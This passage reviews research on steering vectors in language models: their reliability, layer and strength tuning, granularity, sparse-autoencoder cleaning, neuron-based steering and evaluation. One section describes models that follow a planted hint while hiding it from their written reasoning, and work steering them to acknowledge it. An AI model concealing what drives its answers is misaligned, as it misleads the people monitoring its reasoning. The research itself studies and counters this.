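The same behaviours also tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Each behaviour had one dataset, so this could reflect either the behaviour itself or how the questions were written.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer), but it suggests a practical problem, because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do, and transfer seems to be worst in those cases.

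Transfer to unfamiliar prompts also tests the linear representation hypothesis more strictly than success on familiar ones. Tan and colleagues note that any continuous function looks linear over a small enough range. If the strong form of the hypothesis holds, the same direction should work far from the examples that produced it.

Most of these questions ask the model what it would say or choose. Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reports and behaviour respond to largely separate directions, so a vector that reliably passes this kind of test may still fail to change what a model does.

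### Directional agreement and separation

To predict which behaviours can be steered reliably, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the activations used to make the vector. They took 36 of the same datasets and Llama-2-7b-chat, made each vector from 250 pairs, and tested it at strength 1 on 500 other questions. About a third of all test inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the effects on single inputs follow a bell curve, the average effect is less than half the standard deviation.

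Their first predictor is directional agreement. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the activation with the answer $y^+$ minus the activation with the answer $y^-$. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, and the agreement is their average cosine similarity with it:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

The differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ average to $(3, 0)$ and have an agreement of 0.95. The differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ are just as long, but they have an agreement of 0.32 and average to $(1, 0)$, a shorter vector whose direction resembles neither of them.

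The second predictor is how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. Braun and colleagues project each activation onto $v$, which gives one number per activation, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of these numbers in the two groups and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ their variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4. A cut-off halfway between the averages would then misclassify about 2% of the activations, assuming bell curves. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and the cut-off misclassifies about 31%.

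Behaviours with high agreement and high separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Both relationships were statistically significant across the 36 datasets, and agreement and separation also correlated with each other.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that in the most steerable datasets, a single difference $\Delta_i$ was typically about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the agreement would equal the reciprocal of this ratio. It would be roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours, which puts a typical example about 60 degrees away from the vector,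 and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

The cancellation also complicates the comparison. Braun and colleagues added every vector at strength 1, so a vector half as long moved the activations half as far. Behaviours with low agreement would therefore show smaller average effects even if their directions were equally good. The share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because lengthening a vector makes its effects larger but usually doesn't change their sign.

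Braun and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign that the model has no single coherent direction for the behaviour. The answer labels offer another explanation. Because the activations come from the label itself, each difference probably contains a large component for A versus B as well as one for the behaviour:

$$\Delta_i = b \pm t$$

Here $b$ is the behaviour's component and $t$ is the label's, which takes a plus sign if the desired answer is A. If the two are at right angles and the labels balance, the agreement is $\|b\| / \sqrt{\|b\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$. A label component 1.7 times as long as the behaviour's lowers the agreement to 0.5, and one 3.9 times as long lowers it to 0.25. In this model, $b$ is the same for every question, so low agreement means only that $b$ is small relative to $t$. Real differences surely also contain components that vary with the question, but we can't distinguish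 the two causes of low agreement from the score alone.

Braun also trained two kinds of linear classifier on the same activations, and these separated the two groups in even the least steerable datasets with little or no overlap. This doesn't show that the model represents those behaviours cleanly, because the classifiers were trained on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With so many entries, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups of training examples, even if they are labelled at random.

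### Changing the training prompts

Better examples might give a more reliable vector. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of training prompt, each combining up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They used the same format for the test questions throughout.

No kind of prompt clearly did better than the others, and each left between 29% and 43% of inputs anti-steerable. But for the same behaviour, vectors from two kinds of prompt were often very different, with average cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were generally easy to steer with the others, often with correlations above 0.8.

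Braun concludes that the model's representation of a behaviour limits how reliably it can be steered, and that better training data can't fix this. But an input that responded well to one vector often responded poorly to another, and for some kinds of prompt the two vectors' effects were negatively correlated across inputs. Which inputs fail depends partly on the vector, even if the number of failures depends on the behaviour. Combining several vectors for the same behaviour might therefore prevent some of the failures.

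Instructions did make the activation differences agree much more closely. When the prompt contained an instruction and no answer, a vector made from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. Reliability didn't improve, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a goal. If every pair contrasts the same two instructions, the difference between those instructions goes into every $\Delta_i$ and raises the agreement, even if it is unrelated to how the model later answers a question. Leaving out the answer also removes the label component $t$.

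Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviours that share one kind of prompt, but not for choosing between kinds of prompt. The second conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the test questions had the same format as the original training prompts, which may have favoured vectors made from those prompts. Braun also stresses that the evidence is correlational. A coherent representation might cause both high agreement and reliable steering.

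### Why the 50-behaviour study found no relationship

Bas and Novak measured something different, so their result, that separation had no relationship with trait scores across 50 behaviours, does not necessarily contradict these findings. The distance between two groups is little guide to how much they overlap unless their spread is also known. Two groups whose averages lie 4 apart have a $d'$ of 4 if their standard deviations are 1, and a $d'$ of 1 if their standard deviations are 4. Bas and Novak's measure would treat these cases as equal if it used only the distance.

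The tasks also differ. Braun and colleagues needed to change the relative probability of two tokens, while Bas and Novak needed a whole answer that expressed the behaviour. A vector that makes "Yes" more likely may not keep a model talking like a pirate for a whole paragraph.

Finally, Braun and colleagues scored the change on each input, whereas Bas and Novak scored the average level of the trait in the steered answers, including any that was present without steering. Bas and Novak's vectors also came from contrasting instructions, which probably gave all 50 behaviours fairly high directional agreement, with too little variation to correlate strongly with the trait scores. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the evidence for the relationship that Braun and colleagues found comes mainly from multiple-choice questions in one model from 2023.

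### Steering for faithful reasoning

Written reasoning provides a harder test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if a model follows a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, that reasoning can mislead anyone who monitors it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tried to make models acknowledge such hints. They added one of four hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an unethical insider tip, always pointing to a wrong answer. They built the steering vectors by contrasting reasoning that mentioned the hint with reasoning that didn't.

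Their main score takes account of inputs that move the wrong way. If $n_{\text{conv}}$ is the number of answers that mention the cue only with steering, and $n_{\text{regr}}$ the number that mention it only without steering, the change in acknowledgement over $n$ questions is

$$\Delta_{\text{ack}} = \frac{n_{\text{conv}} - n_{\text{regr}}}{n}$$

In several cases both numbers were large and nearly equal, so the average hid considerable movement in both directions. Some of this movement may be random, because even a small change to the activations can change how a long piece of reasoning unfolds.

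Only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably. With the professor cue, steering raised acknowledgement by 26 percentage points on the MMLU exam, by 10 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and by 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers that concealed the cue fell from 31% to 5%, while the share of all answers that followed the cue rose only from 32% to 35%. The vector seems to have made the model acknowledge the cue more often without making it rely on the cue much more.

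In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets pointed in moderately similar directions, yet steering had almost no effect on MMLU or BBH and only a small one on GPQA. This shows that finding a similar direction repeatedly isn't enough for steering to work, though it doesn't directly test Braun and colleagues' predictor, which compares example pairs within a dataset rather than finished vectors from different datasets. The model's later layers may not use the direction for this purpose, or the layer may have been a poor choice. Nguyen and colleagues picked the layer with the most accurate probe, but across the four cues on GPQA, probe accuracy was unrelated to the effect of steering.

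The vectors were also largely interchangeable. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector made with one cue worked about as well on another cue as that cue's own vector, and the size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions. In Qwen, vectors from MMLU and BBH raised acknowledgement on GPQA even though they had no effect on their own datasets. Gemma's BBH vector worked on the other datasets even though it did not point the same way as their vectors. A vector's failure on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that the vector is bad.

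### One vector for four tasks

The strongest challenge to the idea of one direction per concept is *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, published in November 2026 by John Hewitt of Columbia University. Under the simple form of that hypothesis, steering with a larger multiple of a concept's vector should express the same concept more strongly, and steering with the sum of two vectors should express both concepts. Hewitt constructed counterexamples to both predictions.

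The first counterexample is a single vector $v$ with four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. At each strength, adding $v$ steers the model towards a different task and no other. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. The second counterexample is a pair of vectors that steer towards two different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step until the steered model produced the desired outputs.

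Hewitt attributes these results to highly non-linear processing in the model. Some of the pattern could also arise if each answer can show only one behaviour, even if each behaviour's score changes linearly. Suppose three invented behaviours have scores of $\alpha - 1$, $2\alpha - 4$ and $3\alpha - 9$ at strength $\alpha$, and the model shows only the highest-scoring one.

| Strength | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Third behaviour | What the model shows |
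|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | First |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Second |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | Third |

The same kind of competition can make the sum of two vectors produce a behaviour that neither produces alone. Suppose one vector adds 3 to the first behaviour and 2 to the third, and another adds 3 to the second and 2 to the third. Separately, they produce the first and second behaviours, but their sum adds 3, 3 and 4, so it produces the third. Competition probably can't explain all of Hewitt's results, though, because an answer can have negative sentiment and show most other behaviours at the same time.

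On either explanation, a vector that elicits a behaviour isn't necessarily the model's own direction for that behaviour. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reaches a similar conclusion from more ordinary vectors, made with four steering methods for 950 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. When Shukla broke each vector down into the features of a sparse autoencoder, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Sparse autoencoders are imperfect, though, so the mismatch could come from the features or their labels rather than the steering vectors.

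Hewitt's counterexamples don't show that a difference-in-means vector for honesty will steer toward something else at twice the strength. Hewitt used gradient descent to search thousands of dimensions for vectors with an unusual property, and averaging examples does not favour that property. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages of activations are no more natural than trained vectors, which often steer better. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses trained vectors in general, but researchers normally train a vector for one task, not for four tasks at four strengths. The training goal is therefore what makes Hewitt's vectors unusual, not the training method.

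Ordinary vectors have mostly behaved more regularly. For well-steerable behaviours, Tan and colleagues' scores rose almost linearly with strength, and readers' ratings of disgust and fear rose steadily in the experiments on emotional tone. These tests covered a limited range of strengths and one vector at a time. Combinations have been less regular. In the 2024 comparison, for example, truthfulness and compliance eventually traded off against each other. Hewitt's results are a good reason to test each vector at the strength and in the combination that will be used.

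### The linear structure that remains

Hewitt accepts that adding vectors and training linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. He objects to relying on linearity as a general rule. In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* had already advised researchers to look beyond linear methods.

Individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward networks, provide independent evidence of linear structure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps explain why a vector added at one layer can still have its intended effect many layers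 later. These results don't show that a broad behaviour such as humour has a single direction, since the neurons' outputs may stand for much narrower concepts.

Geometry also partly predicts steerability outside Braun and colleagues' datasets. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) predicts how steerable a sparse autoencoder feature is from how similar its direction is to its nearest neighbour's. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.49 in the condition with the strongest result. That is enough to help choose between candidate features, but it leaves most of the variation in steerability unexplained.

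Other researchers keep the idea of a direction but suggest that its effect depends on the input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes that each concept has a central axis, and that whether steering succeeds also depends on where the activation lies in the plane perpendicular to that axis. Under this hypothesis, the model is sensitive to steering only in some sectors of the plane, which would explain why the same vector works on one input and fails on another.

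The strength can also depend on the input. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analyses an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat itself when solving maths problems. The edit turned out to be equivalent to steering along a fixed direction $v$, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. In simplified form,

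$$h \leftarrow h + (s \cdot h)\,v$$

where the sensing vector $s$ determines how far to push. Training $s$ improved the results further. The correction for social bias described earlier has the same form, except that it uses one vector both to measure the activation and to change it.

This rule moves an activation in the opposite direction when $s \cdot h$ is negative. The rule could therefore correct some anti-steerable inputs without a new direction, if the activation contains enough information to identify them. ZhiW's evidence is about repetition in one very small model. Repetition is a much simpler target than the personality and ethics questions on which Tan and colleagues found the most variation.

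## How much tuning a concept needs

If some inputs only need a different strength, the same could be true of whole concepts. Many studies steer every concept at one layer and one strength, so a low score may mean that the model has no usable direction for the concept, or only that the researchers chose the wrong layer or strength. Von Rütte and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by trying 372 settings per concept and model, but few people have the resources to do that for every new vector. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts that seem unsteerable do have a useful vector, but that finding the layer and strength at which it works takes a lot of tuning.

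### Searching over layers and strengths

Robertson and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B toward 20 concepts. Ten were manners or traits, such as humorous, professional, sycophantic and evil, and ten were topics the model should bring into every answer, such as cooking, cryptography or the Golden Gate Bridge. They made the vectors with the persona recipe, using five pairs of instructions and 100 questions, which gives 500 activation differences per layer.

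A trial tests one layer and one strength. The steered model answers 100 new questions, and another model, Gemma 3 12B, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The trial's score is the average of the two:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{concept} + \text{coherence})$$

Testing nine strengths at each of Llama's 80 layers would mean trying 720 settings. The researchers instead ran a 50-trial search, with an algorithm choosing each new setting based on the results so far. They measured difficulty by how many trials the search took to first reach 95% of its own best score. If the best score was 90, the threshold was 85.5.

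Reaching 95% of the best score took 13.7 trials on average. A trial on Gemma 3 27B takes about four and a half minutes on one data-centre GPU, including judging, so 13.7 trials take about an hour. But someone steering for a new concept can't know when they have reached that level, so they might run all 50 trials, which takes nearly four hours. They also need test questions and a judge for the concept.

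### Choosing layers before the search

Much of the search covered layers where steering was unlikely to work. To avoid these layers, Robertson and colleagues compared the 500 activation differences at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. A layer's alignment score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these differences, a measure similar to directional agreement. Layers with high alignment were more likely to steer well at some strength. The researchers still built the steering vectors from activations averaged over the reply, because those vectors steered better.

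Limiting the search to the 15 best-aligned layers cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, or about 40%, and changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average. The gain was largest in Llama, where the limit reduces the number of settings from 720 to 135. The number of trials varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.7 before the limit and 8.0 after.

The limit noticeably hurt the result in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. In most of these, alignment peaked at different layers in the prompt and in the reply. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, prompt alignment was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, which the limit excluded. Adding the 15 layers with the best alignment in the reply fixed this case and reduced the number of failures from eight to four. Both alignment scores are available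 before any steering, so a researcher can widen the search when they peak at different layers.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends heavily on the concept, but their detailed results only partly support this. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layer was between 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts, so a researcher who steered every concept at layer 30 would probably have done fairly well. The best strength varied more, from 1.5 to 4.75. It averaged 3.7 for topics and 2.4 for manners and traits, and topics needed more strength in the other two models too. Several of the best strengths are at or near the top of the range tested, so a wider search might have found better settings.

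### Did the search make every concept steerable?

The results for Gemma 3 27B are good evidence for the claim about tuning. On average, the best steering score was only about 2 points below the score for the best of five prompts. Humour, which had needed extensive tuning in 2024, reached 86.6 with steering and 86.0 with the best prompt. The comparison favoured steering, because the researchers picked its best score from many trials on the same test questions, but picked the best prompt from only five.

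The claim fits the other two models less well. The average best score was 87 in Gemma 3 27B, 78 in Llama and 75 in Gemma 2 2B. Coherence makes up half of the score, so an unsteered model that writes perfectly coherent text without expressing the concept scores 50. The best setting for evil reached only 55.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 59.9 in Llama, which may be little better than no steering. Such a failure can't be detected from the number of trials, because a search that never finds a good setting can still quickly reach 95% of its own low best score.

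Low scores don't always mean that steering failed. In Gemma 3 27B, steering scored lowest on apathy (74.2) and self-deprecation (76.2). Prompting did even worse, averaging 63.7 and 68.4, because the judge gave the prompted answers less than 50 for coherence. An apathetic answer barely addresses the question, so a model that expresses apathy well will lose points for coherence whether it is steered or prompted.

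The choice of concepts also limits the claim. A model can add any of the 20 to nearly any answer. None of them depends on the request the way appropriateness does, so a better layer or strength might not help with appropriateness.

### Granularity

Some concepts took many trials even when the search covered only well-aligned layers. Robertson and colleagues suggest that their directions change from one question to the next, and they measure this with granularity. For each pair of instructions $p$ and question $q$, let $u_{p,q}$ be the activation difference scaled to length 1. Then let $A$ be the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these vectors, and $\gamma$ the average over only those pairs that share a question:

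$$\gamma = \text{average of } u_{p,q} \cdot u_{p',q} \ \text{ over } p \neq p', \qquad G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

With five pairs of instructions and 100 questions, there are 124,750 pairs of vectors, and only 1,000 of them share a question. $A$ therefore almost entirely measures how well the directions agree across questions. A granularity of 1 means two vectors agree equally well whether or not they come from the same question. A higher value means the directions agree within each question but change between questions.

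Suppose the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$ for half of the questions and $(0, 1)$ for the other half. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a length of 0.71, so its cosine similarity with $(1, 0)$ is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0}{0.71 \times 1} \approx 0.71$$

and the same for $(0, 1)$. Vectors for the same question agree perfectly, so $\gamma = 1$, while about half of all pairs are at right angles, so $A \approx 0.5$ and $G \approx 2$. Steering at strength 1 adds only half of what each question needs. Strength 2 adds all of it, but also adds an equally large vector that belongs to the other questions. With $k$ perpendicular directions the similarity drops to $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.1 for a hundred.

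Real concepts are much less extreme, with scores between 0.73 and 1.30. Across the 60 combinations, concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (rank correlation −0.46) and to need more trials (0.37). The published scores show the first relationship within each model too, with rank correlations of −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't come from pooling the three models. Still, a correlation of this size leaves most of the differences between concepts unexplained.

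Granularity scores below 1, which make up 21 of the 60, are also hard to interpret. Two vectors that share a question always come from different instructions, while a fifth of the pairs from different questions share their instructions. If the wording of the instructions affects the direction more than the question does, $\gamma$ can fall below $A$. A low score can therefore mean that different instructions produce different directions, rather than that the concept has a stable direction.

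### How much the question matters

Robertson and colleagues also divided the variation in direction by its source. The question accounted for 42% of it, the instructions for 16%, and specific combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. They see the question's share as a basic limit on what any single vector can do.

That is probably too strong. Each question's average direction comes from only five vectors, so it still contains about a fifth of the variation specific to single combinations, and about 10 of the 42 percentage points would appear even if the question had no consistent effect. The percentage also doesn't show how large the variation is. For vectors of length 1, the total variation around the average is about $1 - A$. If the overall agreement is 0.9, the question accounts for $0.42 \times 0.1 \approx 0.04$, which is too small to matter much for steering. If the agreement is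 0.2, it accounts for $0.42 \times 0.8 \approx 0.34$, which is more than the squared length of the shared direction.

The researchers tried three ways to correct for the question effect on eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B. All three failed, which supports their view that the effect is hard to avoid with one vector. Giving more weight to consistent instructions raised the score by 0.1 points, and leaving out the least consistent instruction lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the direction in which the questions differed most lowered the score by 18.8 points, because that direction was almost perpendicular to the concept.

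### Subjective and concrete concepts

If subjectivity made concepts hard to steer, humour should have one of the highest granularity scores and topics should have some of the lowest. The table shows granularity scores for half of the concepts, averaged over the three models.

| Concept | Granularity | Best score, Gemma 2 2B | Best score, Gemma 3 27B | Best score, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
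| Hallucination | 0.87 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Cryptography | 0.88 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Professional tone | 0.92 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Moralising | 0.95 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| Sycophancy | 1.01 | 64.0 | 84.8 | 67.6 |
| Humour | 1.08 | 76.3 | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| Evil | 1.13 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 59.9 |
| Media references | 1.15 | 59.6 | 87.6 | 69.8 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.15 | 61.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 |
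| Numbers and dates | 1.22 | 68.6 | 87.8 | 78.3 |

Humour is only slightly above the middle of the 20 concepts, and sycophancy is about in the middle. Numbers and dates have the highest average, and people would rarely disagree about whether a text contains them. Professional tone, which people could easily disagree about, is near the bottom.

Robertson and colleagues nevertheless describe humour and sycophancy as consistently dependent on context, because the question accounts for a large share of the variation in the directions for these concepts. This is compatible with a granularity close to 1. If the directions for humour vary little overall, the question can still account for much of that variation. The researchers also took the two measurements at different points, with the shares measured in the replies and granularity at the end of the prompt, before the model has written a joke.

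They suggest that specific concepts have high granularity and abstract ones low. Cryptography is an exception, as are cooking and the sea, at 0.97 each. How much the wording has to change with the question may matter more. A model can mention encryption in much the same words in any answer, but a useful book recommendation or date depends on the subject. That would also fit the failure to impersonate Marie Curie. It doesn't obviously explain the Golden Gate Bridge, which is the same in every answer, unless much of the direction concerns how to connect the bridge to the question.

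The low granularity scores for professional tone and hallucination may also be misleading. Assistants usually write in a professional tone already, and steering toward it worked best at layer 5 in Llama and layer 2 in Gemma 2 2B, far earlier than for any other concept. The vector may have had little to change. For hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, two of the five instruction pairs gave directions that differed from the rest at most layers. This disagreement lowers the granularity score, so hallucination may look more stable than it is.

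### More examples and better examples

Adding examples is the simplest way to improve a vector, but it soon stops helping. Suppose the activation differences all have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $A$ with one another. The average of $n$ of them then has a typical similarity with a new example of about

$$c(n) = A\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)A}}$$

With $A = 0.25$, this is 0.25 for one example, 0.44 for 10 and 0.49 for 100. It can't exceed $\sqrt{A} = 0.5$, however many examples are used. A few dozen varied examples therefore remove most of the random error, but adding more of the same kind can't remove the real differences between questions.

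Changing how much each example counts in the average can help more. In Gemma 3 27B, a few activation differences for the Golden Gate Bridge were about ten times as long as the rest and dominated the average. When Robertson and colleagues scaled every difference to the same length before averaging, the best score rose by 6.5 points. The same step improved results for 12 of the 20 concepts in that model but gave no consistent benefit in the other two models. Leaving out instructions that were inconsistent with the rest seemed worthwhile in only 6 of the 60 combinations, and the largest gain was 3.2 points.

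Short artificial examples can also be better than real ones. ZhiW found that a repetition vector for Qwen3.5-0.8B was substantially more effective when it came from short made-up pairs, one with repetition and one without, than when it came from the model's own maths answers. Real answers differ in many ways besides repetition, and those differences probably added noise to the vector.

*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) uses no examples, only a few words for the concept. The method reverses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into the words it is likely to output. In Qwen3-1.7B, this worked well for writing in capital letters or speaking in an odd manner. Vectors for complex behaviours were brittle and caused hallucinations, presumably because a few words can't specify such a behaviour.

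### Cleaning vectors with sparse autoencoders

Another option is to reduce the noise in the activations before averaging them. Researchers have disputed how useful sparse autoencoders are for steering since Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that simple baselines outperform them. But an autoencoder can also improve an ordinary vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one to split each activation into features and pick the $k$ features that best separate examples with the concept from those without it. They multiply these features by a factor $m$, convert the result back into an activation and compute the vector as usual.

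For difference-in-means, this is the same as adding an extra term to the original vector $v$:

$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average value between the two groups, and $d_j$ is the direction the autoencoder assigns to that feature. $v$ still contains noise, but the selected features outweigh it when $m$ is between 10 and 100.

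The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers with the desired behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Concept | Difference-in-means | Cleaned | Probe | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Accepting correction | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Short-sightedness | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
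| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

The cleaned vector did better in every comparison, and answers stayed about as relevant on average. But each figure comes from 50 prompts, so the rise from 18% to 24% for sycophancy is a difference of three answers.

Cleaning also makes tuning harder. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of $k$ and five of $m$ in this model, which gives 35 versions of the vector even before choosing a steering strength. If they picked the best version using the same 50 prompts, part of the gain comes from having more attempts. They acknowledge that this search takes a lot of computation and that the method needs an autoencoder already trained for the model. They steered every concept at layer 25, so a search over layers might have helped the original vectors as much as cleaning did.

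Picking features by their apparent meaning isn't reliable either. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to represent blue, but their examples and later connections differed on closer inspection.

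### A wider range of concepts

Better extraction could also make more concepts steerable. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) reports steering toward human languages, programming languages, science subjects, Shakespearean English and different meanings of an ambiguous word, some of which earlier contrastive methods couldn't elicit. The method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept and no matched pairs.

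At each layer, they train a predictor $f$ to recognise the concept, but unlike an ordinary probe it can be non-linear. The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to the activation $h$ would raise the prediction most. They combine the gradients for all $n$ training examples into a matrix,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

and then retrain the predictor so that differences along the directions that matter most in $M$ count for more. After several rounds, the steering vector is the direction along which $M$ is largest. If $f$ were linear, every gradient would equal the probe weights $w$, and the method would return the ordinary probe direction.

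Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer, so they don't have to choose a layer, which takes up much of Robertson and colleagues' search. The steering strength still varies by concept and model. The method also produces one fixed vector per layer, so it doesn't help when a concept's direction changes with the question.

It is less clear that the non-linear predictor is responsible for the wider range. On one hallucination-detection test with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 93.8% accuracy using all layers combined, compared with 93.5% for logistic regression. Logistic regression was slightly more accurate with only the best layer. Detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering, so the predictor could still have a larger advantage in steering. But a language or writing style is also easy to steer with a constant vector, because it can appear in any answer in much the same way.

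*UniSteer* replaces the constant vector with a network that can change each activation differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train this network to turn random noise into activations that match a written description, such as "Be helpful". To steer, they move the current activation partway back toward noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired one. Moving it further back makes the steering stronger. Because the result depends on the starting activation, the method could in principle handle fine-grained concepts.

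The same network works for many concepts, and it had the highest persona trait scores in all three models that Shi and colleagues tested. But it was trained on about 270,000 examples, compared with 512 for each difference-in-means vector in their persona comparison. Each language model also needs its own network, and the largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters. The results show that one network can replace many vectors, but they are weaker evidence about concepts outside its training data, because much of that data came from the same collections as the tests.

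### Single neurons as steering vectors

A model's own neurons may provide usable steering vectors without extra training. When a neuron in a feed-forward network is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used these vectors for steering. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings, with help from a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

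This removes the need for labelled examples, though someone still has to find the right neuron. Neurons are plausibly a good place to look. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which take considerable computation to train. But a concept may not have its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found in their companion study that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a broad behaviour such as humour may also be spread across many.

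Steering with single neurons also requires a search for the right strength. To build the Neuron Persona Library, *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* steered with the vector of each of the model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons, in both directions, and asked the model who it was. The search began with a vector 1.25 times as long as a typical activation and tried up to three weaker ones if the reply was incoherent, which took about 2.1 replies per neuron and direction. In 3.9% of the final replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The experiment used only one question, so a neuron that produced a persona may have a different effect on another prompt.

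## How success is measured

Researchers choose a steering layer and strength by searching for the setting that scores highest, so the choice of score can change both the setting they select and which concepts appear easiest to elicit. Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to show each of their 20 concepts. The sycophantic answers averaged 95.0 out of 100 for showing the concept, the second-highest figure, but only 60.2 for coherence. Sycophancy therefore ranked eighteenth on the mean of the two scores, which was also used to search for steering settings.

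### Multiple-choice probabilities

With multiple-choice questions, researchers compare the probability of each option with and without the vector, so nobody has to judge any text. Apart from the effects of answer letters described earlier, the main concern is that a change in these probabilities may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

A steered model can answer a question differently depending on whether it is given options to choose from. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat with a published vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. With "Yes" and "No" as labelled options, the model chose "Yes". Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

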